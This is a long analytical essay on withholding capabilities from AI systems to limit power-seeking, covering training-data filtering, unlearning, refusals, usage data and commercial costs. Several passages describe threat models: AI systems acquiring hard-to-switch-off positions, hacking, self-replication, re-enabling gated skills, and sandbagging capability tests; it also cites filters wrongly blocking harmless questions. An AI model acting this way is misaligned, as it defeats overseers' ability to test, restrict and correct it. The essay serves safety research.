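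To illustrate the argument about results, suppose a task has 200 steps, each of which takes a machine one second to perform and a person one minute to approve. An agent finishes in under four minutes, while a tool that needs approval for every step takes nearly three and a half hours. But if only five steps could do serious damage, a system that pauses for those alone would finish in about eight minutes. So the pressure Branwen describes is strongest against approving every step, and weaker against a few well-chosen checks. He accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there."

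Events since then have mostly supported him. In 2021 few systems both planned and understood their situation, and Carlsmith could still cite this as a possible clue to which kinds of system would matter economically. In 2025 developers released many more agents and let them act with less supervision. Then in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, spread very quickly. Developers typically build such agents from language models by training them further on multi-step tasks and connecting them to browsers, files and other programs. This is close to what Carlsmith expected from the available methods.

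The spread of agents is good evidence that people want them, but weaker evidence that nothing else could do the same work. Doubts about reliability and security have kept some organisations from using them. Their spread also doesn't show that agents with these abilities will seek power, since the models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested rarely broke rules to finish a task. But it does make it seem unlikely that the whole industry will voluntarily build only tools.

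### Can systems that do not plan add up to one that does?

A developer might try to get the benefits of planning without building a planner. Carlsmith imagines using several systems to automate a chief executive's long-term planning. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. A second generates plans that should score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

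Together, these systems try to increase the company's earnings, though none of them does so individually. As a group, they use a model of the world to choose a plan that serves an objective and then carry it out, which is all that agentic planning requires. Carlsmith accepts that the group as a whole plans, and adds that its designers built it to do so.

The group can also have strategic awareness. Suppose the second system proposes cutting prices, buying the only supplier that rivals can use, or bribing a regulator. The first predicts that these would earn $100 million, $140 million and $160 million. The third predicts that the judges would reject the bribe, so the fourth starts work on buying the supplier. The group has recognised a source of power and begun to acquire it, although no member has power as a goal.

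If the directors wanted to control the supplier, this is not power-seeking in the sense that matters here, because they intended it. But suppose the next plan to score best is a ten-year contract that would make the group of systems extremely expensive to switch off. The group would choose the contract for its predicted earnings, even though no system in the group has any preference about being switched off. The directors might not notice the cost of switching the group off until they wanted to replace it.

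The predicted judges offer only limited protection. If the third system wrongly approves one illegal plan in a thousand, and the second generates 5,000 illegal plans, about five will get through. These may well be among the most profitable plans, since breaking the law often makes money if nobody objects. If the group searches harder for good plans, it will also find more of these mistakes.

Splitting up the work has the advantage of letting people see and change the objective. They can read the plans before anything happens and replace the third system with actual judges. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues would put any planning in ordinary program code that people can inspect, and have the predictor check what the code proposes to do. Their safety argument covers only the predictor, though, and leaves the safety of the whole system for later work.

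Carlsmith expects companies to automate more and more of these steps, because people will increasingly slow the group down. Even a person who stays in the process may make no difference. If a manager approves every plan after a quick look, the group behaves much as it would without him. Withholding planning from each system therefore isn't enough to prevent power-seeking by the group.

### Short-term objectives

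Developers could instead allow planning but give systems short-term objectives. Carlsmith classes this as controlling objectives rather than capabilities. A system whose objectives cover only the next few hours has less reason to hide its intentions for a year or gather resources it will never use. It is also more likely to give up power after using it.

How short-term an objective must be to avoid giving a system reason to seek power depends on what the system can do. Suppose a system wants to complete as much work as possible in four hours, and could double its speed by breaking into other computers. If the break-in takes three hours, it has one hour left at double speed and completes two hours' worth of work instead of four, so it does better to leave the computers alone. If it becomes a better hacker and needs only one hour, it can complete six hours' worth by breaking in. Its objective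 is as short-term as before, but it now has a reason to seek power. Carlsmith also mentions that a system might interfere with the clock that measures its deadline.

It may be hard to give a system short-term objectives. Training on tasks with many successive steps seems likely to produce longer-term ones, and developers now do a lot of such training. METR and AISI have found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is growing quickly. This growth does not show that the systems care about anything beyond the current task, because a system can work on a job for days without caring what happens afterwards. Carlsmith thinks it may be easier to test whether an objective is short-term than to test for most other properties of a system's goals, since the difference between short-term and long-term objectives is fairly coarse.

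People will also want AI systems to pursue long-term aims, such as running a factory or winning an election. They could do this with short-term systems, just as a company could automate its chief executive with systems that don't plan. One system could write a five-year plan in an afternoon. Each morning a new copy could read the plan, do that day's part and leave notes for the next copy. Each copy's goals would cover only its own day, but the series would pursue a goal for five years and might acquire whatever the plan called for. The long-term objective would be in the plan and the notes, where people could read it, as long as the copies wrote down everything that mattered.

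## How can a skill be withheld from a model, and does it stay withheld?

A model that can't plan still has its other skills, and a person or another program can do the planning and use them. To withhold the skills themselves, a developer can change what the model learns in training, alter the model afterward, or check its inputs and outputs. Some of these approaches are much easier to undo than others.

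### Filtering the training data

The surest way to withhold a skill from a model is never to teach it. Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text from an enormous collection. Before this stage, the developer can run a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over the collection and delete whatever it flags. The model then trains from scratch on the remaining text.

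O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this method to withhold biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to pick out suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. They then deleted every document in the main part of the training data that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. For the last stage of training, they also tried a milder version, in which they used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and restored them. This cut deletions at that stage from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

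Filters of this kind delete a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At that setting, a developer deletes about five harmless documents for every four hazardous ones.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers on artificial documents. The best was a large language model following written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data, so a smaller model scanned the data instead. In one version, the large model then checked what the smaller one had flagged. This worked less well than using the smaller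 model alone and slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge, perhaps because the artificial documents were unlike real ones.

Filtering with the smaller classifier lowered the trained model's score on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a one-third reduction in the score above chance. But the unfiltered model knew so little that there was not much to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same filter would work on a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

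Deleting whole documents is also crude, since a long history of a city may contain one paragraph about its plague. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they withheld medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

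The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a skill from the few examples that slip through. GPT-2, an early language model, is a mild precedent, having picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

### Confining a skill to parts that can be deleted

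A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous text, because the whole model learns from whatever it misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to make these misses less harmful. They reserved a small part of a model for the unwanted subject, trained the model on everything, and then deleted that part. Their method has four steps:

1. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part changes.
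2. When it trains on text that is clearly harmless, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
3. When it trains on text that nobody has labelled with confidence, the whole model can change.
4. After training, the researchers set every parameter in the reserved part to zero.

Unwanted knowledge could leak into the rest of the model at the third step, but little of it did. Once the labelled examples have made the reserved part good at the subject, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. In one test, researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterwards. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled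 amount.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model four small extra modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run yields 16 possible models. With filtering, each of those models would need its own training run.

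To measure how much of a subject a model still has, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio:

CR = (training after which an ordinary model predicts the subject's text equally well) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing, and a ratio near 0 means it has lost almost everything. When half of the training data had no labels, the average ratio on the withheld subjects was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 after deleting modules. With complete labels, the two methods did about equally well.

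A company can remove a skill by deleting the module that contains it before release, or gate the skill by keeping the module and switching it on only for approved customers. A gated skill is still on the company's computers, so a misaligned system that gained control of them could switch the module on for itself.

| Experiment | Largest model | What was withheld | How much went | Collateral loss |
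|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-relevant biology | Scores fell to chance on one form of the test | None found outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Medium-sized | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One third of the score above chance | None that was significant |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Scores fell to near chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slightly worse at biology |
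| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | More than two kinds of filter removed | About 5% of the training computation |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | About as much as filtering removed | Small |

All of these models are far smaller than the ones leading companies sell. The tests measured what a model knew about a subject or how well it predicted text on it, but not whether it could carry out a long task, which a system would have to do to gain power.

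### Unlearning

A developer who has a finished model and doesn't want to train another can try to remove a skill with a little more training, which is called unlearning. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces random internal activity while harmless text produces the usual activity. The model may then score as low on an ordinary test as one that never saw the dangerous text.

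Most of the knowledge seems to survive unlearning, however. Shilov and colleagues withheld biology from models in several ways and measured how much new biology text each model needed to catch up with an unrestricted one. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, and a model with part of its network deleted needed 92 million. Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison for medicine and found that the gap grows with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model caught up with about one thirteenth of the text that their best filtered model needed.

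O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, called circuit breaking, which also disrupts a model's internal response to dangerous text. Its effect wore off even after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons, whereas the filtered models did not regain dangerous skills from that training. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own business could therefore restore a dangerous skill without meaning to.

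Unlearning therefore aims to remove a skill but, so far, mostly suppresses it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress true facts by training models on documents that another AI system had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Refusals and filters on use

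In refusal training, the developer shows a model many dangerous requests, with a refusal as the correct answer to each, until the model refuses similar requests by itself. The training does not try to remove the model's abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, cites an argument that such training suppresses these abilities like a wrapper, leaving them intact underneath.

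Refusal training can still be useful for a model that has lost a skill, since a confident wrong answer about medicine may be worse than none. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, their best filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one. They think the filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words to recognise a medical question. A model trained without whole medical documents did much worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

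A company can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to screen each conversation. If the classifier detects danger, the company can block the reply or pass the request to a weaker model. This is suppression if it applies to everyone, and gating if approved customers are exempt.

Anthropic built a classifier of this kind for conversations about nuclear weapons. It was 96% accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Because dangerous conversations are rare, a classifier this accurate can still flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is dangerous and the classifier is right 96% of the time about both kinds. In a million conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 40,000 harmless ones.

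Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was in use, some of them in conversations about current events. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Outsiders can only partly check such claims. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against misuse for weapons meet its own standard, but the public version omits details that might help an attacker. Leaving them out is reasonable, but readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

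Filters also protect only the conversations they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months. Removing the bioweapons knowledge from the model would have protected those conversations too.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering has not worked for everything. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is easier to filter because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a developer can delete its source. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests from almost anywhere in the data, because that tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

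This is a hypothesis about knowledge and tendencies, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test it on skills such as hacking. But it suggests that a skill should be easier to filter out if it depends on facts the model could not work out for itself than if the model can build it from general ability.

Knowledge of pathogens depends mostly on facts that can only be found by experiment. Suppose a laboratory measured how long a certain virus survives on steel, and the result appears in a handful of papers. A model cannot deduce that result, however clever it is, so the developer can withhold it by deleting those papers and everything that quotes them from the training data.

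Hacking is different because the information a hacker needs is often in the program under attack. A good programmer who has never read about hacking could still notice that a shop's website lets customers edit the price before they pay. Hackers also use facts that a filter could remove, such as lists of known flaws and the names of useful tools. But the filter could not remove the ability to spot what a program's author overlooked without also removing much of the text that teaches the model to program.

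Research papers on computer security and networks made up 0.25% of Roland and colleagues' training data, and ordinary program code made up about 15%. Deleting the cybersecurity module removes what the model learned only from the papers and leaves nearly everything it learned from the code. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted research papers, so we can't tell from their results whether the deletion would make it a worse hacker. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

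Roland and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories with some topics withheld. One model that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through training, because the other stories use much the same words and grammar. In larger models trained on real text, the compute ratio for withheld subjects was lower. The researchers suspect that a larger share of what big models learn about a subject is specific to it. If so, facts become easier to isolate as models grow, but this may not help with a skill that consists mainly of reasoning well about code.

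The evidence that removal works is fairly good for pathogen knowledge and nearly absent for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because it overlaps so much with defending computers. It also lists as open whether dangerous skills can emerge from training data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

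More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries reached a similar conclusion after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They consider filtering training data an effective way to limit what a model knows about biological attacks and cyberattacks. They also consider it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, but they say nobody yet understands which kinds of capability it works for. They are less hopeful about unlearning, because the most durable methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of further training. They are also less hopeful about refusals and filters, which skilled attackers can consistently get around, though doing so takes much more effort than it used to.

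### How a withheld skill can return

Even a skill that is truly gone may come back. Carlsmith calls this the problem of preventing problematic improvements.

The system may be trained further. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the withheld material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. They point out that this is still not very much. Anyone who can train a model for 100 steps can probably train it for several thousand, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop people from trying. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to put together.

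How hard it would be for a misaligned system to restore a withheld skill depends on where it works. A system that has escaped from its developer would need computers and suitable data to retrain itself. One that helps an AI company choose training data for its next model might only need to let through documents that teach the skill.

Documents supplied during use are a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a short passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, since they lacked the facts but could still understand them. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, so it complements filtering well. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood further training and supplied documents at the same time.

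O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find such a document can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is a fair point about misuse, but it is less reassuring about power-seeking, where the system itself would use the document. An agent that can search the web can look up what its developer deleted. It could also run a program that already contains the skill, as Riegler and colleagues' small model did.

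Memory could have the same effect more slowly. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose an agent fails to get into a locked-down file store on Monday, writes down what it tried and why it failed, and reads the notes before trying again on Tuesday. It may improve for weeks without any change to its parameters, and filtering its training data would not prevent this. Erasing the notes would prevent it, but customers want agents that remember their work.

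Rathi and Radford see an advantage even here, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject will probably write out many more steps than one that knows the answer, which gives a monitoring program more to examine.

The facts that filtering removes most easily are also the easiest to give back, because they fit on a single page. Filtering leaves general ability in place, though that would be much harder to supply in a document. This is a particular problem for hacking, where a filter might remove a model's knowledge of known flaws and standard tools but leave the programming skill to use them. The model could look up the missing knowledge in seconds.

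### Can anyone show that a skill is gone?

A developer will want to test whether a restriction worked before relying on it. Two of the experiments above used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024 that now looks less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They had to discard the items that other models could answer from the options alone, and to write a version that never shows the model the options together.

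A model might fail even a better test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have a reason to do so if it has a faulty objective, recognises that it is being tested, and expects its developer to remove or restrict any dangerous skill it shows. The developer would then release the model in the mistaken belief that it lacks the skill.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill, and that a model with the skill fails a test 5% of the time even when it tries to pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill falls from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the skill would fail deliberately. A failure then leaves about a 19% chance that it has the skill. Repeating the test can lower this only to about 17%, because repetition makes chance failures less likely, but a model that fails on purpose can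 do so every time.

Passing a test for a withheld skill is much stronger evidence than failing it, because a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks. Tests are therefore better at showing that a restriction has failed than that it has worked.

A developer that has filtered the training data also has a record of what the model was trained on, and this evidence doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The record is most useful for checking whether the model was exposed to particular facts. It is less useful for hacking, because a model could have learned that skill from text that nobody would think to delete.

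A developer can also give a copy of the model a little training on the withheld subject and measure how fast it improves. Roland and colleagues did this with about half a million tokens per subject, to test whether each method had removed knowledge or only hidden it. Models that had undergone unlearning recovered most of what they seemed to have lost, whereas those with deleted modules recovered much less. A model that was deliberately underperforming would probably also improve suspiciously fast, since it would not need to learn the subject again. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to such training as strong evidence that a model lacks a skill. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that the test gives only a lower bound on what a model could do, because someone may find a better way to bring the skill out.

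## What does withholding a skill cost in lost usefulness?

Even a developer who could prove that a skill was gone would have to decide whether the model was worth building without it. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update to an international review of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that limiting what a model can do may conflict with commercial objectives. Their example is coding, which customers value highly and attackers can also use. How much usefulness is lost depends partly on what one counts.

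### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a developer withholds hacking from a general-purpose model. Security firms that would have paid to use it to test their clients' networks can't, so the value of that work is lost. The model may also get slightly worse at ordinary programming, which is a collateral loss. Operating the filters and checking who the customers are also costs money. Some flaws in hospital software stay open because nobody found them. The hospitals may never have been customers, in which case the developer's accounts would not show this loss to society.

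Withholding a skill loses less than the full value of the work, because customers have alternatives. If a firm can pay a person $120 to run a security test that the model would have run for $20, losing the model costs the firm $100, not the full value of a secure network. A weaker model that can do part of the job reduces the loss further.

Removing or suppressing a skill prevents people from using it for legitimate work. Removal needs little upkeep once the model is trained, whereas suppression may need filters that run for as long as the model is on sale. Gating still allows most of this work, but the developer has to check every request and every applicant.

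Few figures are available on what restrictions cost to run. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic spent between 6% and 12% of its computing resources on safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. That monitoring covers much more than withheld skills, so restricting one skill should cost less. The cost may also be falling: Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic's newer system for blocking harmful requests catches more of them and costs far less to run than the old one.

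Strict gating also means turning away paying customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These breaches probably include rival AI companies training their models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic would be glad to stop. The figure covers all breaches, so a gate on one dangerous skill would put much less of this revenue at risk. But it leaves out honest customers who would give up rather than prove who they are.

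The developer and its customers bear most of these losses, but people who deal with neither bear most of the loss to society. They would also suffer most of the harm if an AI system seized power. A developer that considers only its own accounts will therefore underestimate both the losses from a restriction and the harm it is meant to prevent.

### What people use AI for

Usage data give a rough idea of what people find AI useful for. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work, by what they produced. About a third produced something conversational, such as an explanation or advice, and another third produced a written document. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. The most common specific types of output were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

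Coding makes up a larger share of use when we count tasks instead of outputs, because a programmer who asks why a program crashed is doing a coding task but may get an explanation rather than code. Anthropic put coding at 36% of Claude use in September 2025, and The Decoder gives 35% for February 2026. The rest of the work is spread across many tasks. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 work tasks in its January report, and the ten most common, most of them coding, made up only 24% of conversations. By February their share had fallen to 19%. A narrow restriction would therefore leave most conversations unaffected.

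Research use is harder to identify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis was the main activity in a study of 207,049 sessions. It made up 33.7% of research sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did.

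These shares don't measure value, because they count every conversation equally. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many, so one app takes at least 15 times as much text as one explanation. Tokens are not a reliable measure of value either, since a two-line warning about a drug interaction may be worth more than a long report. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

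The June shares also leave out Claude Code and the service through which companies connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic (2026) noted in March that coding was moving from chat to automated workflows. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text processed, and its early focus on coding attracted many of them. Coding therefore probably accounts for far more than a sixth of revenue.

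Claude's users aren't typical either. People in computing and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey and a similar share of use, but hold only 4% of American jobs. A company whose customers mostly want recipes or help with essays would lose much less by withholding a programming skill. The shares also go out of date quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier.

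Finally, the shares don't measure how much skill each task needed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the document from the Singapore meeting, observe that tasks very often don't need the best available intelligence, since people commonly ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries and ideas. Anthropic's figures fit this. Opus, one of its most capable models, handled only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations but 54% of Claude Code sessions. So a weaker model could probably do much of the explaining and letter-writing, and programmers would notice a restriction most.

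### Is research worth less than ordinary work?

People disagree about how much value AI would create by doing research, and the answer matters because research is one of the skills that could give a system the most power. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs and relatively little by doing research.

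Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Government statisticians attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. Spending follows a similar pattern, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private research.

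Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so technology that replaces labour has a far bigger market outside the laboratory. And a company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit, so it has less reason to pay for an AI researcher.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including only one of the five most important. The others also involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

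AI research could be an exception, because AI systems could improve themselves in a loop. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would probably run short of computing power for experiments. If experiments and ideas can replace each other only as easily as machines and workers do in American manufacturing, the loop would stall before software became ten times as efficient. They admit the evidence on this is poor.

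Critics reply that productivity statistics leave out much of the value of research. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to measured output. Past experience with research software may also be a bad guide, since coding agents became good only recently. And AI research could be automated early because researchers are very expensive, failed experiments do little harm, few rules require a human to do the work, and the companies building AI already know the job. Critics add that economic growth is the wrong measure of power. A country that automated research on chips, weapons and computer security might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the second grew faster.

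Events since then support the critics on timing. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly spending on staff (excluding pay in shares) in April. That figure overstates what Anthropic gives up, because the company pays only the cost of running the model. The figure also doesn't show that the work was worth the price. But Anthropic probably wouldn't use so much computing power itself, when customers want it too, unless it expected a large return.

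Erdil and Barnett's idea of a bottleneck also has some support. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output per person rose as employees took up new AI tools, but that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. More code per person isn't the same as faster research, and Anthropic is writing about its own product. Still, it seems that AI research can be automated early without being automated completely, and that most of the money can still come from ordinary work.

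If Erdil and Barnett are right about where AI revenue will come from, a developer could withhold research skills from most customers without losing much revenue. An accounts department, for example, would hardly miss them. But society might lose a great deal. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automated research would by itself probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. An economy that grows at 4% a year instead of 2% is 47% larger after 20 years.

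Their view also implies that research skill would be hard to remove on its own. If research depends on the same abilities as other jobs, such as using a computer, working with people and finishing long projects, a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at those jobs too. The model would then lose an enormous amount of usefulness, even though losing research alone would matter little. Withholding one subject, such as pathogen design, would sacrifice much less, because the model could still do most of the data analysis that scientists now ask for.

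If the critics are right, a restriction on AI research would hurt the developer more than any other user of its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. A developer can avoid this loss by withholding the skill only from the public. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give worse answers, without telling users, to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. After an outcry, it said it would openly send those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

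Fortune (2026) quotes one of the critics, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the reverse, that only the company with the best model should be forbidden to use it for frontier AI work. His proposal points to the weakness of restricting only customers as a protection against power-seeking. That restriction gives up less usefulness, but it leaves the skill in daily use inside the company, where a misaligned system could do the most with it.

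### Power and commercial value compared

The table compares how much power each skill could give a system, based on the routes described earlier, with how much people pay for the skill and for the ordinary work closest to it. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured power and value on a common scale.

| Skill | Power it could give a system | Commercial value of the skill itself | Closest ordinary work, and its value |
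|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High | Moderate: security testing | Programming: very high |
| Persuasion | High, if it reaches the right people | High: marketing and sales | Writing, teaching and advice: very high |
| Weapons-relevant science | Moderate, because it needs physical work | Very low | Biology, chemistry and medicine: high |
| Software engineering | Moderate alone, high with other skills | Very high | Nearly all technical work: very high |
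| Physical engineering | High, given a factory | High | Manufacturing and design: high |
| Strategy | Depends on the system's position | Moderate: planning and consulting | Business advice and analysis: high |
| AI research | High, especially inside an AI company | Low for most customers, very high for AI developers | Programming and data analysis: very high |
| Self-replication | High, if the copies survive | Almost none | Running servers and cloud software: high |

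A skill can confer power without having much commercial value. Hardly anybody wants to buy a model that can secretly copy itself onto rented computers, so withholding that ability would sacrifice almost no usefulness if it could be removed on its own. But a model copies itself by moving files, renting computers and starting programs, and customers pay for help with all of these. Removing those skills would make the model useless to anyone who runs a website. It makes more sense to restrict what the system is allowed to do, for example by requiring approval before it opens accounts or spends money.

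Of the skills in the table, weapons-relevant science looks like the best one to remove, because the dangerous facts are of so little use to legitimate customers. Removing it still hinders neighbouring work, and crude filters can hinder that work more than necessary. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was sent to the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, an immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the same filters. Carlsmith's cancer researcher would be difficult to build on a model whose filters reacted to that word. These complaints show that the filters' mistakes affect people with legitimate questions, but we can't tell from them how often the mistakes happened.

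Both of the right-hand columns show a large loss of usefulness from withholding persuasion. In Anthropic's data, 80% of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work. Conversations that produced plans or strategies were more mixed, at 44% work and 49% personal, and the work plans were mostly for new businesses or online content. Customers do need the understanding of people and institutions that strategy depends on, though few seem to need help with military strategy.

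In most rows, then, the price depends less on the dangerous skill than on the ordinary work beside it.

### Does a narrower cut cost less?

If that is right, withholding a skill should sacrifice little usefulness if a developer can remove that skill alone, and much more if many other skills have to go with it. Suppose a hypothetical product earns 100, of which 50 comes from software work, including 4 from security work.

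A narrow restriction on hacking might lose three quarters of the income from security work, or 3 of 4 units. It might also lose 2% of the other 46 units of software income, or 0.92, for a total loss of 3.92. A broad restriction might withhold all advanced coding and give customers a weaker model instead. If the weaker model keeps 60% of the software income, the loss is 20 units, about five times as much.

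| Invented restriction | Security work lost | Other software work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 2% collateral loss | 3 | 0.92 | 3.92 |
| Narrow, 10% collateral loss | 3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Broad, weaker model keeps 60% | 1.6 | 18.4 | 20 |
| Broad, weaker model keeps 95% | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The narrow restriction loses less usefulness than the broad one until it spoils about 37% of the other software work, which is a wide margin. The experiments described earlier mostly found small collateral losses, though not for hacking. Precision matters more as the neighbouring work gets more valuable. Once the restriction spoils more than about 6.5% of the other software work, that collateral loss is greater than the loss of the security work itself.

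But the last row is a problem for the claim, because the broad restriction costs the least of the four if the weaker model keeps 95% of the income. So the cost also depends on how good the replacement is. A good replacement could make the restriction worthwhile if customers rarely need the level of skill that makes a system dangerous. For example, a program that runs a shop's website doesn't have to be better than the best human hackers. But a weaker model that still does 95% of the security work may still pose most of the danger.

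The same doubt applies to the narrow restriction. It is worth the lost usefulness only if it works, and a model that is good at programming may be able to rebuild most of the skills that were removed. Suppose the narrow restriction lowers the chance of a successful grab for power by 30%, and the broad one lowers it by 80%. The narrow one sacrifices less usefulness for each point of risk reduction (0.13 against 0.25), but it can't provide the full 80% reduction if a developer wants that.

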